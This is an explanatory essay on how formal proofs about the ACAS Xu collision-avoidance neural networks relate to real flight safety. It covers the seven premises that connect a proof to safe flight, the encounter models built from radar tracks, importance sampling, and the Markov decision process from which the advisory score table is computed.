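# From proofs about the ACAS Xu neural networks to safety in the air: what is guaranteed at each step

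## What ACAS Xu is, and the steps from a proof to safe flight

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu) is designed for large unmanned aircraft. It tracks nearby aircraft, estimates whether one of them is about to come dangerously close and, if so, instructs the remote pilot or an automatic function on board to climb, descend or turn. RTCA and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write technical standards for aircraft equipment, published the ACAS Xu standard in December 2020.

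Computer scientists know ACAS Xu because of 45 small neural networks. Researchers at Stanford University and MIT Lincoln Laboratory made them before the standard existed, by compressing part of a prototype's decision logic. The networks became a common test for programs that prove mathematical properties of neural networks, for example that no input within a certain range can produce a certain output. Such a proof is exact, but it covers only a single run of a single network. Safety in the air also depends on how other aircraft behave, what the sensors detect and whether anyone follows the system's instructions.

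### A last resort

Collision avoidance is the last of three layers that keep aircraft apart, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation. The first layer is planning: authorities design the airspace and limit the flow of traffic so that few conflicts arise. In the second, air traffic controllers keep aircraft a set minimum distance apart. Collision avoidance is needed only when both have failed. A controller may then act on an alarm from ground equipment, a pilot may see the other aircraft and turn away, a device on board may issue an instruction, or the aircraft may miss each other by chance.

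American flight rules assume that a pilot on board can see other aircraft, but an unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board. Operators have made up for this with chase planes, ground observers and airspace closed to other traffic, according to EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020). To share airspace with other traffic, an unmanned aircraft needs a "detect and avoid" system, which has two functions. The "remain well clear" function acts early, suggesting changes to the flight path that keep a conflict from growing into a hazard, while there is still time to consult the controller. The collision avoidance function acts late and issues instructions rather than suggestions. ACAS Xu performs both functions.

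International rules require flight crews to follow a collision avoidance order even when it conflicts with the controller's instructions. Controllers typically learn of the order only when the crew reports it by radio, so nobody but the pilot is in a position to catch a bad order in time.

### From hand-written rules to a computed table

The airline industry began work on a collision avoidance device in 1955. A year later the American scientist John Morrel proposed basing alerts on time rather than distance, an idea that today's equipment still relies on. The time left until two aircraft are closest is roughly the distance between them divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. At a distance of five nautical miles, that is 30 seconds if the gap is closing at 600 knots and 90 seconds if it is closing at 200 knots.

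A collision over San Diego in 1978 led the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to develop the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), and a collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986 led Congress to require it. The requirement took effect in December 1993 for airliners with more than 30 seats. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, developed the TCAS logic, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes its long involvement in testing it.

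TCAS II, the version now in use worldwide, gives only vertical instructions, such as climb, descend or level off. Engineers wrote its rules by hand and corrected them as experience exposed gaps. Version 7.0 could reverse an instruction from climb to descend, but not while two aircraft that were converging in altitude stayed within 100 feet of each other. On 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, a controller told a Tupolev to descend while its TCAS II was telling it to climb. The Tupolev's pilot followed the controller, the crew of a Boeing 757 followed their own TCAS II instruction to descend, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people. EUROCONTROL counted eight more cases with the same geometry in European airspace over the next five years. Version 7.1 closed the gap with a rule that reverses one aircraft's instruction if the other is not complying, provided that at least 4 seconds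 remain before the closest approach and at least 10 have passed since the first instruction.

Since 2009 the FAA has funded a successor, ACAS X. Its designers write a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and a list of penalties, high for a collision and lower for a needless alert or a reversal, instead of writing the rules themselves. A computer then works out the best instruction for each of a very large number of situations and stores the results in a numeric table. In flight, about once a second, the equipment estimates where both aircraft are and looks up what to do. Designers can change the system's behaviour by changing the model or the penalties and computing the table again, but they no longer have a set of rules that a person can read through and check.

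Within the ACAS X family, ACAS Xa is the successor to TCAS II on airliners. Johns Hopkins APL, one of the laboratories that developed it, reports in the news item *The Future of Uncrewed Aerial Systems Depends on Public Trust* that its standard appeared in 2018 after hundreds of millions of simulated encounters. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, admitted it to the international rules from 3 November 2022 through *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*. ACAS Xo adds modes for special cases such as approaches to parallel runways, and ACAS sXu is for small drones. A version for helicopters, ACAS Xr, was still in preparation in April 2025.

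ACAS Xu is the first operational system of this kind to order turns as well as climbs and descents. Older surveillance could not measure another aircraft's horizontal position precisely enough for that, but the position reports that many aircraft now broadcast are precise enough. ACAS Xu also uses radar to detect and avoid aircraft that broadcast nothing. TCAS II requires an aircraft to be able to climb at 2,500 feet a minute, which rules out many unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu requires only 1,000 feet a minute, or 2,000 when it strengthens an earlier order.

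### Advisory, NMAC and risk ratio

The aircraft carrying the system is called the ownship, and the aircraft it must avoid is called the intruder. The system's instructions are called advisories. The prototype networks have five: clear of conflict, which means no action is necessary, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

Engineers rarely measure such systems by collisions because there are too few of them. Even advisories are uncommon. EUROCONTROL found about one TCAS II advisory per 7,250 flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. Engineers usually count near mid-air collisions (NMACs) instead of collisions. In an NMAC, two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Most NMACs do not end in a collision. The ACAS Xu standard uses "safe separation" to mean the absence of an NMAC,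 which allows aircraft much closer together than air traffic controllers do.

The risk ratio compares flying with the system to flying without it:

risk ratio = P(NMAC with the system) / P(NMAC without the system)

Both probabilities refer to the same set of encounters. An encounter is a pair of aircraft tracks that pass close enough for collision avoidance to matter. As an invented example, if 100 out of 10,000 simulated encounters end in an NMAC when nobody manoeuvres, and 8 do when the ownship follows its advisories, the risk ratio is 0.08. Some of those 8 might have ended safely without the advisories, so a system with a low risk ratio can still cause some NMACs. The ratio also doesn't measure how often encounters happen.

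### Three things called ACAS Xu

The name covers a standard, a table and a set of networks, and much confusion comes from running them together.

The ACAS Xu standard, published in 2020, is some 1,800 pages long. EUROCAE's *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020) gives the algorithms for tracking intruders and choosing advisories, written in the programming language Julia. The decision logic reads tables computed in advance, and neural networks do not appear in EUROCAE's description of the standard. Equipment must reproduce the expected results of a prescribed test suite. EUROCAE also lists optional modifications, such as offline-table scaling, which in effect stretches or shrinks the geometry of an encounter to make the alerts more or less sensitive. The test suite does not cover these modifications, so a manufacturer who adopts one must make a separate safety case. Replacing the tables with networks would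 be a larger departure from the standard, so it would presumably require a separate safety case too.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the prototype table as the horizontal half of an early ACAS Xu. The table gives a score to each of the five turning advisories at 120 million combinations of distance, angles, speeds, time and previous advisory. The version used in the paper was already a thinned copy, 180 times smaller than the table originally computed. In the standard, as EUROCONTROL describes it, a horizontal advisory is an order to turn left or right towards a target direction, at an expected 3 degrees a second, with no counterpart to the prototype's weak turn.

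The 45 networks approximate that thinned table. The table took up more than two gigabytes, too much for the certified computers that aircraft carry. Julian and colleagues thought anything under 120 megabytes would be small enough. The networks take up about a thousandth of the table's space and give nearly the same advisories, though not everywhere. So a proof about one of the networks applies to an approximation of a reduced copy of a prototype, and does not automatically carry over to equipment built to the 2020 standard.

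No network version appears to have flown or been certified. A prototype of ACAS Xu flew on NASA's unmanned Ikhana aircraft in 2014, but Julian and colleagues, who mention the flight, do not claim that a network was used. They call the use of neural networks in certified safety-critical avionics "unprecedented". Later work treats certification as an unsolved problem. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* explores how to compress the table while preserving safety, and *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* uses ACAS Xu as a trial case for an industry standard on machine learning that a joint working group was still drafting. In slides from a research institute in Toulouse, Pagetti (2023) presents the networks as a proposal from Stanford and pairs them with a backup for the places where they copy the table badly. The International Federation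 of Airworthiness has described this research proposal as if it were the existing product, writing that modern implementations compress the table with deep neural networks.

Even the table-based product is new. Merlin Labs announced in spring 2024 that it would combine ACAS Xu with its automatic pilot, and planned to start in simulation. The company told *Inside Unmanned Systems* that commercial adoption of the standard "has been slow" (*Detect and Avoid Goes Autonomous*). As of April 2025, European authorities had not approved ACAS Xu for operations in their airspace.

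### Seven premises between a proof and safe airspace

Simulation, however extensive, tests only a sample of the situations a network could face. Julian and colleagues ran their networks through millions of simulated encounters and still thought this was not enough to guarantee correct behaviour in every state. They pointed to Reluplex, a program that searches for an input on which a network violates a stated condition. If the search finishes without finding one, no such input exists. They suggested that this method could prove that a network always alerts when an intruder is nearby.

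A proof about the ACAS Xu networks shows that for every input in a set X, the output lies in a set Y. People care about a different claim, that the probability of a collision across all future flights is acceptably low. Deriving the second claim from the first takes at least seven further premises.

1. The modelled encounters resemble real ones. If real intruders turn more sharply than modelled ones, a table optimised for the model may give poor advice, and a simulation that uses the same model will not reveal it. The section on encounter models examines how researchers built them from recorded flights.

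2. The decision problem captures what matters. The computed advisories are best only relative to the costs and the simplified motion that the designers chose. The section on the decision problem and its score table tests those choices.

3. Table, network and surrounding code carry out the solution. Each step from the full computation to a network loses something, and further code adjusts the scores before the system selects an advisory. The sections on the score table, on single networks and on surrounding software each test part of this.

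4. The proved property is the right one. A network that always alerts when an intruder is near may still order a turn towards it. The section on proofs about one network looks at the properties that researchers chose, and a later one at an attempt to derive the property from a proof about aircraft motion.

5. Good single decisions add up to safe flight. An order to turn left and, a second later, an order to turn right may each be defensible, and an aircraft that alternates between them goes straight on. A section on whole flights tests this premise.

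6. Sensors, software and pilots behave as assumed. A correct advisory for the wrong position is a wrong advisory, and so, in effect, is one that the pilot ignores. The section on sensors, surrounding software and pilots takes up the evidence.

7. Traffic levels and the other barriers are as assumed. With ten times as many encounters, the same risk ratio yields ten times as many NMACs. The section on simulation in the ACAS Xu standards asks how far their evidence covers this.

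If one of the seven premises fails, the theorem about the network is still true, but it is no longer a reason to believe that the aircraft is safe. The aircraft may still be safe for other reasons, and the case for the 2020 standard does not depend on proofs about these networks. ACAS Xu is a favourable case for this kind of reasoning because its networks imitate a table that anyone who has it can consult. The section on more general learned systems discusses what happens to the seven premises when there is no such table.

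## Encounter models: statistical descriptions of how aircraft meet

A proof about a network covers every input in its range equally, including positions that aircraft almost never reach. The probability of an NMAC, however, depends on how often aircraft reach each position. Real NMACs are too rare to estimate this probability by counting them, so engineers simulate millions of encounters. An encounter model generates these encounters and must produce each kind about as often as it occurs in real flight. Premise 1 holds if the simulated encounters resemble those that ACAS Xu will face.

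MITRE built the first American encounter model for TCAS in 1984 from the data of 12 radar sites, and it covered only climbs and descents. ICAO and EUROCONTROL later added turns, but allowed each simulated aircraft only one turn and one change of vertical speed. In 2006 three US government departments and agencies, including the FAA, asked MIT Lincoln Laboratory for new models. *Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2009) used radar tracks to show that real aircraft often manoeuvre several times in the last minute of an encounter.

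### From radar tracks to counts

The laboratory distinguishes two kinds of encounter. In a correlated encounter, both aircraft carry a transponder, a device that answers radar with an identity code and an altitude, and at least one of them is in contact with air traffic control. A controller has probably already warned at least one of the pilots, so the movements of the two aircraft are related. In an uncorrelated encounter, no controller is likely to be involved, because either one aircraft has no transponder or both are flying under visual flight rules, which require pilots to avoid each other by sight. The laboratory assumes that these aircraft come close by chance, each moving independently of the other.

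Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) built the correlated model in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* from recordings made by more than 120 American radars between December 2007 and August 2008. The recordings cover 21.2 million flight hours by aircraft with an individual code from air traffic control and 2.9 million by aircraft sending 1200, the shared code for visual flight. Software joined the radar reports into tracks, merged tracks of the same aircraft from different radars, and searched for pairs that came close, as judged by a loosened version of the rule TCAS II uses to declare a threat.

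This search found 5.2 million candidate pairs. Quality checks cut them to 943,386, and 599,794 remained after the researchers set aside pairs in which both aircraft were sending transponder code 1200. They then removed formation flights, approaches to parallel runways and encounters in airspace reserved for special uses such as military training, because aircraft in these situations often fly close together on purpose. That left 411,867 encounters.

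Radars report a position only every 5 to 12 seconds, and altitude comes in steps of 100 feet. The researchers therefore deleted impossible jumps, replaced each point with a weighted average of its neighbours, and filled in the gaps to get one point per second. To choose the amount of smoothing, they tried several settings on sample tracks until the noise disappeared and the manoeuvres remained. Such averaging makes an abrupt manoeuvre look somewhat gentler than it was.

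Sixteen variables describe each encounter. Six concern the meeting: the altitude layer, the class of airspace, the horizontal and vertical distance at closest approach, the angle between the two headings, and whether the second aircraft is ahead of or behind the first. The other ten describe the aircraft, five for each: its type of code, starting airspeed, acceleration, turn rate and vertical rate. The model divides the values of each variable into bins, with nine for turn rate.

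The bins allow some 450 billion combinations, so 411,867 encounters could never fill a table with one probability for each. A Bayesian network gets around this. It is a diagram in which arrows join the variables that depend directly on one another, together with a small probability table for each variable. The variables whose arrows lead into a given variable are its parents, and its table gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the entries gives the probability of a whole encounter:

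P(x₁, …, x₁₆) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(x₁₆ | parents of x₁₆)

For instance, the parents of the vertical miss distance are the altitude layer and the two vertical rates. The other variables affect it only through these three.

Software chose the arrows using a score that reflects how probable the recorded data would be if a given network had produced them. A network with too few arrows misses real connections, while one with too many has large tables with little data for each entry. There are too many possible networks to score them all, so the program tried only some and allowed no variable more than five parents.

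A second network, a dynamic Bayesian network, gives each aircraft's vertical rate and turn rate one second later, mainly from their present values and the altitude layer. Each second depends only on the one before, so a simulated aircraft that has been turning for 20 seconds is no more likely to straighten out than one that has just begun to turn at the same rate.

### Drawing an encounter

To make a new encounter, the program first draws an altitude layer with probability proportional to its recorded count, then draws an airspace class from the table for that layer. In the lowest layer, 1,000 to 3,000 feet above the ground, 22,504 of the 197,960 encounters in the table are in class B, the airspace around the busiest airports. The program adds one to each of the four class counts so that no class has a probability of zero, which gives class B a probability of 22,505 / 197,964, or 11.4%. Between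 10,000 and 18,000 feet, the table has no encounters in class D, the airspace around smaller airports, but the program still draws one about once in 28,000 attempts.

The program chooses the other variables in the same way, picks an exact value within each bin, and then uses the dynamic network to extend both aircraft's motion second by second. In the lowest layer, an aircraft in roughly level flight stays level for the next second 99.7% of the time. At that rate, about one in eight begins to climb or descend within 40 seconds.

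The program simulates the two tracks separately, then rotates and shifts them so that the aircraft pass at the sampled angle and distances. An encounter normally runs from 40 seconds before the closest approach to 10 seconds after it. If the aircraft are already near each other at the start, as when one slowly overtakes the other, the program begins earlier to give the avoidance system time to act.

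Engineers then simulate the same encounter with and without the system. The encounter model fixes the intruder's manoeuvres in advance, so the intruder does not react when the ownship turns. It reacts only if the simulation also models its pilot or its avoidance equipment.

### Weighting rare encounters

Most encounters drawn in this way are harmless, with or without a system, and simulating them teaches little. Importance sampling is a method of drawing dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and correcting for it afterwards. Each encounter gets a weight, its probability in the model divided by its probability in the altered sample, and the estimate is the weighted share that ends in an NMAC:

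P(NMAC | encounter) ≈ (sum of the weights of encounters that end in an NMAC) / N

where N is the number of encounters simulated.

In an invented example, 0.2% of encounters are close, meaning they would end in an NMAC if nobody acted, and the rest are distant. An engineer simulates 5,000 of each.

| | Close | Distant |
|---|---|---|
| Share according to the encounter model | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Share in the simulation | 50% | 50% |
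| Weight of each encounter | 0.004 | 1.996 |
| NMACs with the system | 400 of 5,000 | 1 of 5,000 |
| Sum of weights of those NMACs | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The estimated probability of an NMAC is 0.036% with the system and 0.2% without it, so the risk ratio is 0.18. If the single NMAC in a distant encounter had not occurred, the ratio would have been 0.08. The system itself causes such an NMAC by ordering a needless manoeuvre, and one case here adds more to the estimated probability than 400 failures in close encounters. A sample that concentrates on dangerous encounters therefore still needs many harmless ones.

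Kochenderfer and colleagues suggest altering only the two miss distances. With their example settings, about 17% of simulated encounters are NMACs when nobody manoeuvres. To turn a probability per encounter into a rate per flight hour, an analyst also needs to know how often encounters happen. The laboratory's national average for aircraft with individual codes, over all regions, altitudes and times of day, was about 0.02 encounters per flight hour.

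### Models for other traffic

Most radars give only a horizontal position for an aircraft without a transponder, and that position is often lost in clutter. The first model of uncorrelated encounters, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Uncorrelated encounter model of the National Airspace System version 1.0* (2008), therefore uses aircraft sending transponder code 1200 as stand-ins. The laboratory compared them with tracks from radar echoes alone and judged them representative of ordinary powered aircraft without transponders. *Uncorrelated Encounter Model of the National Airspace System Version 2.0* (Weinert, Harkleroad and colleagues, 2013) rebuilt the model from 2.3 million tracks, totaling over 295,000 flight hours, recorded by 229 radars during four separate weeks of 2010. It added Alaska, Hawaii, parts of the Caribbean and offshore areas.

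They also extended the period the model can describe from one minute to about five. ACAS Xu needs the longer period for its "remain well clear" function. Encounters designed to test collision avoidance may be unsuitable for testing that function, according to *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019).

Gliders and balloons do not fly like powered aircraft, and most carry no transponder. *Encounter Models for Unconventional Aircraft Version 1.0* (Edwards, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2009) presents nine further models, built from more than 96,000 tracks, for skydivers and for aircraft such as paragliders, airships and weather balloons. Most of the data came from satellite navigation receivers, and pilots had uploaded many of the tracks to websites, often for competitions. The tracks show how a paraglider moves but not how many paragliders are in the air,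 so an analyst can use them to estimate the risk in an encounter but not the risk per flight hour.

The collection has since grown, according to Airspace Encounter Models' *Technical Documentation*. It now includes models of low-altitude traffic, built from aircraft broadcasts that the OpenSky Network collects through volunteers' receivers, and a model of air ambulance helicopters, built from 758 flight hours. There were too few small commercial drone flights to learn from, so researchers generated plausible routes from maps of the infrastructure that these drones inspect.

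Encounters near airports required a separate model because the correlated model does not represent standard approach and departure routes. *Correlated Bayesian Model of Aircraft Encounters in the Terminal Area* (2022) describes a model in which the ownship flies a straight approach or departure while the intruder lands, takes off or passes through. The researchers trained one version on airport radar data from 2015 and another on OpenSky data from 2019 and early 2020, to see how much the data source mattered. The model does not cover class B airspace, which is generally the busiest.

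### How far the models resemble real traffic

The developers give several reasons for trusting the correlated model. It is based on over 100 times as many encounters as earlier models were. They chose its structure using a statistical score, whereas earlier modellers had relied largely on engineering judgement. By the end of the nine months, adding more data no longer changed any probability by more than 0.0001.

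Kochenderfer and colleagues also checked two features that are not variables in the model. Crossings, in which the aircraft pass through each other's altitude, made up 12.46% of encounters in the radar data and 11.42% of 10,000 encounters drawn from the model. Encounters with a slow closing speed, which are hard for TCAS II, made up 0.34% of the radar data and 0.56% of the sample. They take this as evidence of realism. The figures are close, but the differences are too large to be due to chance in a sample of that size, so crossings are slightly too rare in the model and slow closures too common. The comparison also used the same recordings from which the model was built. It is therefore good evidence that the model summarises those recordings well, but it doesn't test the model against traffic that the radars missed or that came later.

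The encounter models have known gaps. The correlated model leaves out encounters below 1,000 feet above the ground. Weinert and colleagues found no model for two airliners meeting over the ocean, beyond the reach of radar. Near the coast, coverage depends on the data source. The nearest airport radar used for the terminal model is more than 50 nautical miles from Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard and recorded nothing there, while OpenSky supplied hundreds of flight hours near Martha's Vineyard. But OpenSky misses every aircraft that does not broadcast its position.

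The recorded tracks are supposed to show what happens when no collision avoidance system intervenes, but some of the pilots were probably obeying TCAS II, and others had seen the other aircraft and turned away. The researchers could not tell which. They expected little bias, partly because American pilots followed TCAS II orders relatively rarely. But if pilots increased some of the recorded miss distances by seeing the other aircraft and turning away, an unmanned aircraft may come closer to others than the model suggests.

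Encounter models also become outdated. In 2009 Kochenderfer and colleagues criticised existing American models for being more than a decade old and not reflecting the growth in traffic and regional jets. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) still uses encounters drawn from their own 2007–2008 data, and calls such sets "generally accepted" as standards. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), which presents a method of searching for a system's most likely failures, starts its encounters from the model built on those data. An extended correlated model, trained on more than 500,000 flight hours, appeared in 2018.

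Even up-to-date data cannot describe traffic that does not yet exist. The survey *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) warns that data on new types of aircraft may be insufficient. The table of encounter types in the *Technical Documentation* has a question mark for every pairing with an air taxi, and there is no table for encounters between two unmanned aircraft.

ACAS Xu is meant for unmanned aircraft, which were almost absent from the recordings. Kochenderfer and colleagues noted this in 2008 and urged "special care" in using the model for such aircraft. They thought the model would be appropriate if unmanned aircraft filed flight plans and responded to controllers as other aircraft do, but that turn and climb rates would probably differ. An analyst can correct for some of this by fixing the ownship's speed and manoeuvres. Overwriting the values in a finished encounter is not enough,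 because the variables depend on one another; for example, fast aircraft tend to meet other fast aircraft. One solution is to keep drawing encounters until one matches the chosen ownship. The laboratory was also developing a separate version of the model for the Global Hawk, a large military unmanned aircraft.

With these corrections, the unmanned aircraft meets the intruders that a manned aircraft of the same speed would have met after its pilot and controller had taken their usual actions. The corrections do not account for how controllers will space traffic around an unmanned aircraft whose pilot responds with a delay, or for what happens once the "remain well clear" function has changed its path. Only recordings of unmanned aircraft in ordinary traffic could show these effects.

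### Separate from the model inside the score table

The score table behind the ACAS Xu networks is based on a separate motion model, described in the next section, which gives the probability of each next state for a given state and advisory. The encounter model generates whole flights on which to test the result.

The motion model is much simpler than the encounter model. The score table has no variables for the altitude layer, the airspace class or the intruder's current turn rate, so the encounter model's second-by-second probabilities cannot have been used unchanged to compute it.

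The developers of encounter models wanted to link them more closely to the avoidance logic. In 2009 Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed computing the logic from radar statistics, such as the probability that an intruder will keep or change its turn rate, and said they were experimenting with the idea. A diagram in FAA slides has an encounter model feeding both the optimisation and the evaluation of ACAS X. Neither source shows that radar statistics set the probabilities in the ACAS Xu prototype's table. An indirect influence is better documented, in which designers simulated encounters, examined the results and changed the costs used in the optimisation.

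### Tuning and judging on the same model

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes this process for ACAS Xa, the airliner version. Over fifteen months the team produced nine versions of the logic. They compared each one with TCAS II in simulation, listed its weaknesses, adjusted the costs and recomputed the table. They estimated each version's risk ratio with encounters from the nine-month radar model, and the final risk ratio they report comes from the same model.

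This is less circular than it may sound, because the designers adjusted a limited number of costs against millions of encounters and so are unlikely to have fitted the logic to chance features of a particular sample. But the danger described under premise 1 remains, because any error in the model affected the tests of all nine versions.

Holland and colleagues also used data from outside the model, above all more than 100,000 TCAS II encounters recorded in 21 busy terminal areas. Replaying these encounters helped the team find problems with the alerts. The first version reversed its orders nearly five times as often as TCAS II, and in one encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made a second one impossible. But using the recordings to correct the logic made them part of the tuning too. They also come from encounters in which TCAS II was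 operating, mostly involving airliners and business jets, so they provide little evidence about dangers that TCAS II failed to notice.

The most independent check on safety was a European encounter model. The team lists it as additional validation, but the risk ratios in their paper come only from the American model. They planned a formal tuning process for ACAS Xu as well. That process cannot yet use a comparable set of recorded advisories from unmanned aircraft, because so few have flown with the system.

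## The decision problem and the score table computed from it

To raise the penalty for reversals in ACAS Xa, Holland and colleagues changed one number in a Markov decision process (MDP), a kind of mathematical decision problem, and had a computer recalculate the advisories. The ACAS Xu networks derive from the solution of another MDP, whose advisories are turns instead of climbs and descents. Premise 2 requires this MDP to capture what matters in a real encounter. The first half of premise 3 requires the stored table to preserve the MDP's solution.

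### States, advisories, motion and costs

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a cost for each choice. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. If something in the past matters, the designers have to make it part of the state.

Julian and colleagues list seven state variables for the horizontal half of the ACAS Xu prototype:

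| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | Distance from the ownship to the intruder (feet) |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading |
| v_own | Speed of the ownship (feet per second) |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder (feet per second) |
| τ | Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (seconds) |
| a_prev | Previous advisory |

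The first five variables describe the encounter as seen from above. The sixth, τ, represents all vertical motion. When τ reaches zero, only horizontal distance can prevent an NMAC. The table has no variables for altitude or climb rate, so it cannot distinguish an intruder that will pass quickly through the ownship's altitude from one that will level off there. The state includes the previous advisory because the penalty for a new one depends on what the pilot is already doing. The actions are the five advisories.

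The transition probabilities come from a motion model in which aircraft accelerate at random. The fullest descriptions of this model are for the vertical logic intended for airliners. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos developed an early version at MIT Lincoln Laboratory (*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, 2011), and von Essen and Giannakopoulou rebuilt it at NASA to check it (*Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2014).

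In the rebuilt model, the intruder's vertical speed changes every second by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 180 feet per minute. The ownship's vertical speed varies in the same way until its pilot responds to an order. After a first order to climb or descend, the pilot begins to respond with probability 1/6 each second, which gives an average delay of five seconds. After a strengthened order, the probability is 1/5. The aircraft then accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity, or a third for a strengthened order, until it reaches the ordered rate. A horizontal version instead needs random changes of heading and speed, and a turn of 1.5 or 3 degrees per second once the aircraft responds.

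The random changes stand for everything the model leaves out, such as wind and the intruder pilot's intentions. Each second's change is independent of the previous one, so the model cannot represent a pilot who plans to level off at a particular altitude.

The designers encode their preferences as costs. Holland and colleagues assign a cost to an NMAC, starting an alert, strengthening an order and reversing one. They also assign a higher cost to an order the further it departs from the aircraft's current vertical speed, and a small reward for ending an alert, so that alerts do not last longer than necessary. Only the ratios between these numbers matter, so multiplying all of them by ten would leave every advisory unchanged.

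### One backward step

Let J(s) be the lowest total cost that one can expect from state s onwards, and let Q(s, a) be the expected cost of giving advisory a now and choosing the cheapest advisory at every later step. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, connects them:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)

J(s) = the smallest Q(s, a) over all advisories a

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The equation defines the cost of a state in terms of the costs of later states, so the computer starts at the end of the encounter, where the costs are known, and works backwards one second at a time. This method is called dynamic programming.

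In an invented example, two aircraft will pass each other in one second. Their sideways offset is a whole number of blocks, and an offset of zero when they pass is an NMAC. If the system gives no order, the offset stays the same with probability 0.8 and shifts one block in either direction with probability 0.1 each. If it orders a turn away from the intruder, the offset grows one block with probability 0.7 and stays the same with probability 0.3, because the pilot may react too late. An NMAC carries a penalty of 1 and a new alert carries a penalty of 0.2.

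| Offset one second before passing | Expected cost of COC | Expected cost of ordering a turn | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 blocks | 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 | 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.50 | Turn |
| 1 block | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.20 | COC |
| 2 blocks | 0 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.20 | COC |

The lower cost in each row is J for that state, and the computer uses these values to compute the costs one second earlier. Two seconds before passing, with an offset of zero, COC costs 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.42. Ordering a turn costs 0.2 at once. With probability 0.7 the aircraft moves a block away and there is no further cost. With probability 0.3 it has not moved yet. Continuing the order then adds no cost, because it is already in force, but the chance of an NMAC is still 0.3. The total is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.29, so the system should order the turn now.

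With one second left and an offset of zero, the expected cost is 0.50 if no order is in force and 0.30 if one is. The computer could not tell these cases apart if the state did not include the previous advisory.

Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, point out that the full vertical problem has more possible flight paths than there are particles in the universe. Dynamic programming accounts for all of them without listing them, and an ordinary desktop computer finished the computation in about 10 minutes.

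In the published description of the ACAS Xu table, the best advisory has the highest score, so a score corresponds to the negative of an expected cost. The published networks follow the same convention as Q above, where the lowest score is best.

### What "optimal" means

If a new alert in the example costs 0.05 instead of 0.2, ordering a turn at an offset of one block costs 0.05, less than the 0.10 for COC. The best advisory changes from COC to a turn, although the aircraft, their positions and the probabilities are the same. At the higher alert cost, COC is optimal and leaves a 10% chance of an NMAC that the turn would have removed.

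Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, write this trade-off for a whole encounter as

cost = C + λA

where C is 1 if an NMAC occurs and 0 otherwise, A is 1 if the system alerts and 0 otherwise, and λ is the price of an alert. The expected cost is the probability of an NMAC plus λ times the probability of an alert. At λ = 0.1, the value they picked arbitrarily for their plots, preventing one more NMAC is worthwhile only if it takes fewer than ten additional encounters with an alert. They thought that people might find it hard to choose λ directly and suggested choosing whichever value produces the desired level of safety.

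The same report shows a less obvious case in a simplified problem where every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond. When the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and only a few seconds remain, the optimal policy gives no order, because a collision is likely with or without one and an order would add its own penalty. The 2012 article shows the same gap in the alerts and explains that it shrinks when the model gives pilots some chance of responding at once. The model behind the actual ACAS X logic assigns probability to many delays.

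"Optimal" therefore means having the least expected cost under a particular motion model and set of weights, assuming the system knows the aircraft's state exactly. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that logic optimised for pilots who always respond in the same way can become less safe when real pilots' responses vary.

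The motion model also poorly represents approaches to parallel runways, where two aircraft may deliberately fly close together for minutes, because it assumes that aircraft drift at random. In the 2012 tests, ACAS X issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS in such encounters, and Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos attribute the increase to the model. In his MIT master's thesis, *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*, Smith (2013) concluded that settings tuned for en-route flight are unsuitable for these approaches. He used an automated search to find separate settings, which outperformed TCAS in both safety and alerts.

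The costs can also leave out something important. The first three versions of ACAS Xa that Holland and colleagues tested alerted less often than TCAS overall but ordered more climbs and descents, the most disruptive kind of order. The team then raised the general cost of alerting and added the cost for departing from the current vertical speed. Milder orders replaced many of the climbs and descents, and the last version issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS. The team did not have to correct the optimisation, because it had already found the best logic for the costs it was given.

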